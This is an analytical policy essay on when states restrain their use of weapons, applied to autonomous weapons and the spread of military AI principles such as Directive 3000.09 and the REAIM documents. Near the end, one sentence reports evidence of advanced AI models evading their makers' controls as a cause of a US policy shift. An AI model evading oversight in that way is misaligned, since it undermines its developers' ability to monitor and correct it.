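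Submarine warfare had one of the clearest rules. A 1936 protocol that the main naval powers had accepted required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and against orders. The German navy, which saw submarines as its best weapon against British trade, pressed Hitler to relax the rules, and he had lifted many of them by the end of the year.

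The Royal Navy cared more about battleships and used its submarines mainly to support them. It kept to the protocol until the Norwegian campaign of April 1940, though Germany had been breaking it for months. In the Pacific, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor, without waiting for Japan to wage such a campaign first. At Nuremberg, the judges took Allied practice into account and did not base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law.

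The rule against gas was weaker, since many states had reserved the right to retaliate with it and the United States had not ratified the 1925 ban. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. According to Legro, their armies had done little to prepare for using gas, which they regarded as a nuisance that slowed troops down.

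Fear of retaliation explains the European case about as well. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, who could not retaliate with gas, but made no comparable use of it against American troops, who could. British restraint was also conditional, since commanders prepared in 1940 to use gas on the beaches if Germany invaded. Legro's theory does better with submarines, where Britain held back despite German violations and the United States did not, even though Japan had committed none.

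If culture matters this much, a military that builds a career path and a headquarters around a weapon will probably be less willing to give it up. The Pentagon is doing this with drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. Instructions to the armed services on career fields for robotics were due by 4 December 2026.

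### When armies answer violations with violations

James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) examined how often restraint depends on the enemy in wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of opponents, Morrow scored each side's conduct separately on issues such as chemical weapons, aerial bombing, prisoners of war, civilians and fighting at sea. The scores had four levels, from full compliance to none, based on how large, frequent and clear the violations were.

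Morrow measured reciprocity by testing how well one side's compliance score on an issue predicted its opponent's score on the same issue. The relationship was strong, and it was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better than those that had not. For other governments, ratification by itself made no clear difference.

Compliance also varied by issue, and was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that reciprocity works poorly where individual soldiers can break the rule against orders, because the enemy cannot tell whether a violation was ordered and commanders cannot reliably prevent violations.

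The two sides' scores could match without either side responding to the other, because some wars are more bitter than others and bitterness can make both sides behave badly. The scores are more strongly related when both sides have ratified the same treaty, which makes bitterness less likely to be the full explanation, though states that ratify the same treaties may differ from other states in other respects. The results still suggest that most wartime restraint depends on the other side's restraint.

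Autonomous weapons could fall at either end of Morrow's range. If only a defence ministry can authorise drones to choose their own targets, the decision is as centralised as the decision to use gas, and an enemy can hold the government responsible. If any drone unit can turn on autonomous targeting, violations will look more like the mistreatment of prisoners. A state that wants its restraint to be reciprocated therefore has a reason to prevent its soldiers from turning on autonomous targeting themselves.

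A violation does not always end an agreement either. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes how the Soviet Union broke the SALT II agreement by developing a new missile and encrypting its test data, and broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. In 1986 President Reagan cited Soviet violations in announcing that the United States would no longer observe the SALT II limits. But the United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, although Moscow did not deal with the violations until 1989.

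The strict strategy in the repeated game, in which one breach ends cooperation for good, is therefore harsher than how states have sometimes responded. Egel and Vaynman recommend a proportionate response, partly because withdrawal can do more harm than the breach. When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty over Russian violations, for example, it lost the information the observation flights provided. But Egel and Vaynman's cases are peacetime agreements about stockpiles and tests, and a commander who is losing drones to a rival's forbidden weapon is less able to be patient.

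Egel and Vaynman also distinguish treaties between two states, in which each can respond directly to the other, from treaties in which many states commit to a general standard. They recommend a two-state treaty when the main worry is one rival's behaviour. The United States might therefore find it easier to sustain a limit that China matched than a pledge to the world that China was free to ignore.

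### The moratorium on anti-satellite tests

On 18 April 2022, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or air. It did not make the pledge conditional on other states doing the same. Five months earlier, a Russian test had left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit.

Canada followed in May and New Zealand in July, then Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France before the end of the year. The other members of the European Union joined in 2023, bringing the total to more than 35. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. Only these three countries and the United States have destroyed a satellite in such a test.

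The pledge therefore attracted states that had little to give up, but not those that had weapons to test. The United States gave up little by making it, since it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, could keep its missiles, and has more satellites at risk from debris than any other country. No government is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the announcement, but this is weak evidence that the pledge influenced them, because such tests were already rare. China's was in 2007 and India's in 2019.

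Good radar can detect the debris from a destructive test, so this pledge is much easier to check than a promise about a drone's software. A closer equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a moratorium on something visible, such as public trials of large swarms that attack without an operator. It would probably attract the same kind of members as this pledge.

### Leaving the landmine and cluster munition treaties

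Russia's neighbours are a test of whether states will keep restraining themselves once restraint has become a disadvantage. The dates below are when each state notified the United Nations of its withdrawal and when the withdrawal took effect, six months later.

| State | Treaty | Notified | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
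| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership of the landmine treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Several other members objected.

In a joint statement on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said they made their decision because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown much greater. They wanted their forces to have more freedom to choose weapons for defending NATO's eastern border, and they promised to keep following humanitarian law. Finland gave similar reasons two weeks later. When Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster munition treaty in 2024, the country's defence minister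 argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would not use.

Russia had not defected from these treaties, because it had never joined them. The five states ratified the landmine ban between 2003 and 2012, knowing that Russia, their largest neighbour, would keep its mines. They later judged a Russian invasion more likely, and mines therefore more useful. Their withdrawal is consistent with having given up mines mainly because they did not expect to need them, since a government that objected to mines whatever others did would have stayed in the treaty.

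Norway stayed in the treaty, although it is in NATO and borders Russia. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, publicly regretted Finland's decision to leave and warned that weaker commitment in Europe would make it easier for others to use mines again. Principle seems to have counted for more in Norway, which hosted the conference that adopted the treaty. But Norway also had less use for mines, because its border with Russia is about 200 km long, while Finland's is about 1,300 km.

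These withdrawals suggest that states might also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, which are already useful in a war that several possible members fear being drawn into. They also show that a formal treaty has some value. A minister can cancel a national policy in a day without telling anyone, but the five governments had to explain themselves in parliament and remained bound for six months before they could leave.

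### What voters accept when a rival has the weapon

An elected government has to consider whether voters would support restraint that a rival did not share. In a 28-country Ipsos survey commissioned by campaigners and published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported it. A question like this measures opinion in the abstract, without mentioning a rival or a threat.

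In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz (2016) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, which found that much of the opposition to autonomous weapons was conditional. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops.

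Later experiments have mostly varied other factors. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested whether Americans' attitudes depended on the risk of accidents, on who would be responsible for a mistake, or on the idea that it is undignified to be killed by a machine. Support depended most strongly on whether respondents thought the machine would make more mistakes than a human operator. There was limited evidence that concerns about dignity mattered.

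This counts against the advice that campaigners should stress dignity rather than mistakes, at least in the United States. If the public objects mostly to errors, its opposition will weaken as the software improves, whatever rivals do. But people answering a survey don't suffer the consequences of a war or a machine's mistake, and neither experiment included voters in the other countries that matter. Voters might also judge a state more harshly for developing a new weapon if it had promised not to.

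### The American directive on autonomy

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the most detailed unilateral limit that any major military power has published. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that led its 2023 revision, told reporters that the revision was not a major change of policy (Breaking Defense, 2023). Lawfare and Human Rights Watch largely agreed, though Human Rights Watch considered the policy inadequate.

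The stated aim of the original directive of November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, was to reduce the chance that a weapon would attack something by mistake, whether through human error, a software fault, lost communications or enemy hacking. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps that aim. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The people responsible must be able to audit and explain the technology. A weapon that has passed review needs another one if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval.

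In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning much of this into law, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Senate committee's text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same | The same, plus supervision, a way to intervene or stop the attack, and manual control if the system fails |
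| Senior review | Before development and again before fielding | The same, with clearer rules on modified weapons | The 2023 review, written into law |
| Rules specific to AI | None | Five ethical principles, covering matters such as bias, reliability and the ability to switch a system off | Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target; a register of failures and near misses |
| Outright bans | None | None | Using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
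| Who can change it | The defence department | The defence department | Congress |

The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and its text would not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. The text also gives more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department had asked Congress to cut by two thirds. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, Senate bill S.4784 would require human-oversight rules before the department builds a prototype and oblige the Air Force to keep at least 180 MQ-9 drones from October 2028. The House Armed Services Committee has its own section on updating the policy for autonomous systems. Congress had not completed the defence bill by early December.

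The law now requires the department to notify Congress when it uses the directive's main exception and waives the review, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The department can still waive the review, but it is harder to do so in secret.

### What the 2026 order changes

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, which ordered a revision within 90 days, treats rivals' behaviour as a reason to move faster, but not openly as a reason to abandon human control. It criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI while competitors fielded autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also says that American systems must be reliable, robust and controllable, and that commanders remain accountable.

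A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks to American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he was particularly worried about the compressed timetable. His argument appeals to the national interest, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target may hit American soldiers.

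The Pentagon had still not published a new text by early December, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is late or has decided to keep the revision private. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Whether the new policy keeps both rounds of senior approval will be the best sign of its direction, since the phrase about human judgement is so vague that it could remain in place after almost any change.

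The directive's history fits the idea that the United States restrained itself where doing so gave up little military advantage. Most of its review requirements are things a careful buyer would want anyway, and supervised defences against incoming attacks, for which speed matters most, have always been exempt. American officials also presented the directive abroad as a model, but a hope of influencing other states would not explain why the rules focus so heavily on malfunctions. Pressure to loosen the rules grew as the war in Ukraine and competition with China made cheap autonomous drones more valuable, as one would expect if restraint depends on how much military advantage it gives up.

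### Limits in Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

Britain comes closest to the American approach. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" at any stage of their life. A 2024 instruction to the armed forces set out who must assess the risks of an AI system and be accountable for it. The ministry does not publicly define how much involvement is enough, and a House of Lords committee criticised it in 2023 for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

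China does not appear to have published a comparable procedure for its own forces. In a 2021 position paper, it urged all governments to keep weapons under human control and to be cautious about military AI, but this was a diplomatic statement. In November 2024, President Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing, because neither wants to hand that decision to a machine.

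Russia has told UN meetings that in 2022 its defence ministry adopted a concept on weapons with AI. It has not published a procedure, so other governments cannot tell what, if anything, the concept prevents. Meanwhile, Russian drones with some ability to find targets by themselves have appeared in Ukraine.

Ukraine has no known equivalent to the American directive, though as a party to Additional Protocol I it must review new weapons. Ukrainian officers usually say that a person still decides on each attack. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital technology, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step. Ukraine has too few soldiers and faces constant jamming, so the value of autonomy (u) is about as high for it as it can be. If such drones start to work reliably, only a very strong objection on principle would keep Ukraine from using them.

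None of these governments is known to have adopted a limit because the American directive contained one. The first version came out fourteen years ago, so this record gives little support to the hope that rivals will copy one country's careful procedure.

### Making restraint believable

A rival can respond to a state's restraint only if it believes the restraint is real. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper addresses the danger that a rival might attack first because it feared that AI could give the United States an overwhelming advantage. The stakes are lower with autonomous weapons, but the same ways of making a promise credible apply.

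| Method | How it works | A version for autonomous weapons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state pays a price only if it breaks its word | A public pledge, or a statute | Voters may forgive a broken promise to an enemy |
| Sunk cost | It pays now, whatever it does later | Scrapping a costly development programme | A state that plans to cheat may pay as well |
| Instalment cost | It keeps paying, whatever it does | Funding a permanent review office | The same |
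| Reducible cost | It pays now and recovers the money by keeping its word | A deposit held by a third country | Almost no precedent, and no obvious amount |
| Foreclosure | It makes the forbidden act impossible | A drone that cannot fire without an operator's coded command | The state could build a second fleet without the lock |

Spending money is a poor way for a state to signal that it will keep its word, as a simple model shows. Suppose a rival will start a conflict that costs each side 2 unless it believes the state's promise of restraint. A restrained state would gain nothing by breaking the promise, so it would pay up to 2 in advance to be believed and avoid the conflict. An aggressive state would gain 5 by being believed and then breaking the promise, so it would pay up to 7. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one.

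Tying hands works differently because only a state that breaks its word suffers a penalty. If the penalty for the aggressive state is 3, it still gains 2 by cheating, so it will cheat. If the penalty is 6, it would lose by cheating, so it keeps the promise. The rival still cannot tell which kind of state it faces, since both make the same promise, but it no longer needs to know because both will keep it.

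If cheating would bring the overwhelming advantage that Patell and Guest have in mind, the gain could be too large for any ordinary loss of reputation to offset. They call this the power shift problem. It is much milder when the gain is only a better drone, so ordinary political backlash might be enough to deter cheating. It is unclear whether American voters would provide that backlash. Patell and Guest doubt that the public would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, though they cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which found that the prospect of such punishment can make reassurances credible. Horowitz's experiments suggest that the backlash would be weakest when the rival was visibly arming.

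The paper's other difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, applies fully to drones. A state's intentions can change with its leaders, so a sincere promise today is weak evidence of what the next government will do. American rules on drone strikes have changed with almost every new president since 2013. The directive on autonomy was more stable, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the 2026 order puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews help the directive keep up with technology, but they also mean that a rival can rely on the current text for only about a year. A statute would last longer because no single official could repeal it.

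Foreclosure is the most convincing method in theory. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in locks that prevent their use in a first strike. A lock that must judge whether an enemy has attacked is hard to build and easy to fool. A lock that only checks the weapon's location is simpler, and a state could use such a lock to show that its autonomous drones were for defending its own territory. In practice, jammers and false satellite signals can mislead a drone about its position. The rival would also need access to the drones to confirm that the lock was there and that mechanics could not remove it.

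Patell and Guest also suggest amending Directive 3000.09 to signal restraint. They warn that rivals might infer from a sudden change that the United States had discovered a new capability. The present revision has the same problem, since foreign governments know about it but cannot read it.

An easier step would be for the Pentagon to show that its existing review procedure sometimes stops a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon, when asked that year, would not discuss the review of any particular system. It could instead publish how many weapons it reviewed each year, how many it refused or sent back, and how often it waived the review. These totals would reveal almost nothing about how the weapons perform. Rivals could not check the figures themselves, but members of Congress with access to the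 secret files could contradict false ones.

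## How do voluntary principles spread from state to state, and do they change conduct?

Governments can also try to spread restraint by getting others to endorse the same voluntary principles. The United States has tried this with military AI, and dozens of governments have endorsed documents containing phrases that its defence department wrote in 2020. There is much less evidence that any army tests, buys or uses weapons differently as a result.

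### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as European or liberal states. In their account, norms start with advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found the organisation that became the ICRC. Through it, he persuaded governments to treat medics and wounded soldiers as neutral.

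Once the number of governments that have adopted a norm reaches a tipping point, others quickly follow in a "cascade", even if nobody at home is asking for it. Their leaders want to belong, to look legitimate to their own citizens and to think well of themselves. Eventually following the norm becomes a habit, which officers and lawyers learn in training and nobody debates any more.

Votes for women followed this pattern. It took from 1848 until 1930 for twenty states to grant them, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. From cases like this, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely begins before a third of all states have adopted the norm, which today would mean about 65. Which states adopt it also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, as Britain and France were for landmines because they produced them. The one-third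 figure is a rough guide at best. It comes mostly from norms that succeeded, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had explained why cascades begin.

Governments sign voluntary principles for different reasons, which a list of endorsers doesn't show. Officials who need a policy quickly may copy one from an army they admire, which takes little effort and may not change conduct. Allies have a stronger reason to agree, because forces that share data and targets need to trust one another's software. A defence ministry can also write a principle into its contracts, so that a manufacturer must produce test results before it is paid. If the manufacturer sells the same product to several armies, that requirement can affect countries whose governments never discussed it. Other governments sign to please a partner or avoid criticism. Finnemore and Sikkink expect such pressure to work best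 on states that are insecure about their standing, so it is a poor way to influence a great power.

Alliance requirements and contracts seem likelier to change conduct than imitation or reputation, because somebody checks the product before accepting it.

### The same phrases in four documents

The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, after an advisory board worked on them for 15 months. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In October 2021 NATO adopted six principles that largely match these and add lawfulness. It called them a baseline for its members and a way to keep their systems compatible.

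In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The United States used the summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Two more summits followed, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The last column below is from *Pathways to Action*, the document REAIM (2026) produced in A Coruña.

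| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Political Declaration, November 2023 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | The same, plus "clear human responsibility" | "Appropriate care", and training for "context-informed judgments" | Decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement |
| Purpose | "Explicit, well-defined uses" | "Explicit, well-defined use cases" | "Explicit, well-defined uses" | Testing for "defined use cases" |
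| Records | "Transparent and auditable" methods, data and documents | "Understandable and transparent", with review procedures | "Transparent to and auditable by" a state's own defence staff | "Audit trails" and incident reporting |
| Unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" | "Proactive steps" | A challenge to recognise |
| Misbehaving systems | Ability to "disengage or deactivate" them | The same, as an example of a safeguard | The same, as an example of a safeguard | No clause on switching them off |

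The similarities are deliberate. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) confirm that the clause on bias came from the Pentagon's principle. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration. The clause refers to "unintended" bias because an army might build in a bias on purpose, for example to promote more air-defence officers. Steene and Jenks also explain that the clause on auditing gives no rights to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment.

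As the principles spread, the commitments to them weakened more than their content did. The Pentagon and NATO wrote that they "will" follow the principles. Under the Declaration, states "should" follow them, although endorsers also promise that they "will" implement the measures. In A Coruña, governments invited one another, companies and universities to "consider" risk assessments before deployment, whereas NATO had promised in 2021 to carry out such assessments.

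The newest document is still useful despite its weak wording. Governments that follow it would appoint an official responsible for military AI, record incidents, and train operators before they use a system in the field. It also directly covers AI-assisted targeting, which matters more since the Geneva negotiators deleted human review of AI-identified targets from their text in September.

The two earlier summits produced more general documents. The Hague text invited governments to write their own national principles. The Seoul *Blueprint for Action* had 20 points, including "appropriate human involvement" in the use of military AI.

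### Who signed and who stayed out

No government besides the United States publicly endorsed the February 2023 version of the Declaration, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). More than 50 governments endorsed the revised version, which replaced "effective steps" to ensure lawful use with "appropriate steps" and cut the number of measures from twelve to ten. The weaker wording may have helped win their support, as may nine months of American diplomacy.

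*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an American Society of International Law article, reports that 57 governments supported the Hague text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending at A Coruña signed the declaration there. The list of signatories has since grown to 45, according to *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

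| Document | Endorsing governments | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 at the summit | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 32 at the announcement, more than 50 by March 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No | No |

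Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were also missing from the Hague list. Support came close to the one-third tipping point at Seoul, then fell. This is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, in which many norms never reach the threshold. The A Coruña list does include several states critical for armed drones, including Turkey, Ukraine, Britain, France and South Korea.

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, thought some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn instead think that governments unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign statements the great powers might oppose.

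The list gives some support to both. Twenty-four of the 45 endorsers are NATO members, so American refusal did not stop most allies. But Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are absent. All four depend heavily on American protection and have recently left the landmine treaty to gain more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland also left the treaty for the same reason, but it endorsed the A Coruña document.

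### Votes in the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which has adopted two resolutions on military AI in general. In the first, adopted in December 2024, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of these systems and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In the resulting report, he recommended a dedicated process open to all states. A year later the Assembly adopted the second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

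The United States had voted for the first resolution but objected that the second might lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The second resolution only set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in 2026 and asked UN officials to write a factual summary. Neither resolution binds anyone or opens negotiations.

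The 167 votes outnumber the 45 endorsements largely because most of the 167 states agreed only to keep talking. The forum also matters, as China had recommended working through the UN as early as the Hague summit, and it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Its refusal to sign the later REAIM documents therefore doesn't mean that it rejects every discussion of military AI.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

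The Declaration's February 2023 version contained a clause on keeping people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped it before other governments signed. The Seoul document included the clause in almost the same words, and Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* gives this as China's main reason for not endorsing the document.

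Yet China agreed with the United States on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons only two months after Seoul, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The agreement did not cover autonomous weapons, although *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an agreement about them. It was also narrower than the Seoul clause, which could cover software that warns of an incoming missile, because such software helps to inform a nuclear decision. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself, which may be why China accepted it and not the Seoul clause.

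The two governments published separate accounts of the Lima meeting, signed no treaty and set up no way to check the commitment. Neither appears to have withdrawn it, but the American rules behind it have changed. In June 2026 the White House rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from nuclear decisions. The public text of the replacement has no such ban, though its classified annex may. A December 2024 statute still makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

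Other attempts at a wider commitment have failed to win over the nuclear powers. A 2025 General Assembly resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). An expert commission set up by the Dutch government had recommended a binding agreement, but the A Coruña document leaves the subject out. A government may intend to keep a person in charge and still refuse a rule that lets others ask questions about its command system, so none of this shows that the nuclear powers plan to let software launch missiles.

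### Do endorsements change conduct?

The governments that do sign present the opposite problem. States tend to endorse rules they already follow, so endorsers may behave better than other states even if endorsement has no effect. Suppose 50 states endorse a declaration calling for reviews of AI weapons, and 140 do not. The invented figures below show how many states in each group have such reviews.

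| | Before | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 endorsers | 30 (60 per cent) | 35 (70 per cent) | 10 points |
| 140 others | 28 (20 per cent) | 34 (24 per cent) | 4 points |

The endorsers' figure rose only 6 points more than the non-endorsers'. Even that could overstate the declaration's effect, since the five endorsers that introduced reviews may have been planning them when they signed. A researcher who looks only at the later figures finds a gap of 46 points and may credit all of it to the declaration.

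Political scientists have argued about how much accepting a binding rule changes a government's conduct. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund obligation not to restrict certain foreign payments were more likely to leave those payments unrestricted. In 2005, Jana von Stein accounted for the reasons governments had accepted the obligation, and most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied with a study that matched similar countries and still found an effect. All three studies used decades of records of what governments did, and nobody has comparable records on military AI.

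The Declaration clearly committed the United States to what it was already doing. CNAS observes that the first draft essentially restated American policy. Steene and Jenks cite the reviews in Directive 3000.09, which date from 2012, as an example of the senior oversight the Declaration calls for.

Britain is a less clear case, because its instruction to the armed forces on AI came out in November 2024, a year after it endorsed the Declaration, but implemented a policy the ministry had published in 2022. In NATO, the principles led allies to set up a review board in 2022 to help put them into practice, and in February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard. These changes are organisational, and would affect weapons only if armies refused products that failed the standard.

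Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes weapon reviews a legal duty. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but only about twenty are publicly known to have a standing review procedure. Others may conduct reviews in secret or buy weapons that the seller has reviewed. Still, the treaty has produced few visible procedures in almost fifty years, so a voluntary text is unlikely to have produced many in three years.

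The Declaration's effect on training is harder to judge because armies have their own reasons to want staff who understand their tools. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of AI, which is close to what the Declaration recommends, but the memorandum doesn't mention the Declaration.

Endorsers of the Declaration promised to release "appropriate information" on how they were implementing it. None appears to have reported that its endorsement led to a new review, a rejected weapon or a training course. The endorsers held a plenary meeting and formed working groups, but the process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security.

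### What happened when the author changed its mind

The American reversal is the best available test of how firmly states hold to the principles. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued a strategy that ranks speed above caution. Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of public release, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, a category that includes voluntary principles.

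The strategy also shows that procurement can spread a looser standard as easily as a strict one. It gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services. Under that language, the law of war still applies, but suppliers can no longer impose limits stricter than the law.

Five months later the White House partly changed course. Its June memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the shift to two causes unrelated to foreign commitments: evidence of advanced models evading their makers' controls, and disputes with suppliers.

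The memorandum keeps "reliable" from the 2020 principles unchanged and covers "governable" under controllability, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it. Traceability and equity have no counterpart among its four required qualities. Armies want weapons that work and that they can control, whatever other governments think, so reliability and governability probably survived because they were useful. The documents alone cannot rule out another explanation, that six years of training and testing under these principles had turned them into habits, as Finnemore and Sikkink would predict.

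The principles had some effect while they had support. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 incorporated the five principles of 2020, which turned a general statement into an instruction that American officials had to follow. But this happened inside one department, and there is no equally clear case of the Declaration having this effect in another country.

### Standards that armies set by using weapons

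Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that armies also create norms through practice, not only through debate and written rules. When engineers design a weapon, officers write its manual and crews train on it, they settle what counts as an acceptable amount of human control. They can do this without diplomats' agreement, and the public rarely hears about it.

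The main example is air defence. A crew protecting a ship or a base may have seconds to react to an incoming missile, so since the 1960s armed forces have given more of the work to computers. The operator's task shrinks from finding and judging a target to watching a screen and stopping the machine if something looks wrong. Other armed forces buy the same systems and train their crews the same way. Over time, officials come to regard this kind of supervision as normal human control and judge the next weapon against this lower standard.

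In a 2021 study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Tom Watts found that operators often lacked the time or understanding of the system to exercise real judgement. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. The crews were formally in control but had little basis for challenging the system's output.

Official wording makes this kind of drift easier. The Cove, a professional-education site of the Australian Army, compares the main standards. The United States requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement, Britain "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases defines how much judgement, oversight or care is enough, so whatever armies habitually do can come to count as appropriate.

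A defender of current practice can reply that air defence has stayed a special case. Ships have carried automatic guns against missiles for more than forty years, and governments have not treated this as permission to let machines select people. The American directive's exemption for supervised defences does not cover weapons that select people as targets. On this view, practice has created a narrow exception, which is sensible because a person cannot react in time. The argument is strongest for guns that fire at missiles and weaker for drones in Ukraine, where armies are adopting automatic targeting because of jamming and people are often nearby.

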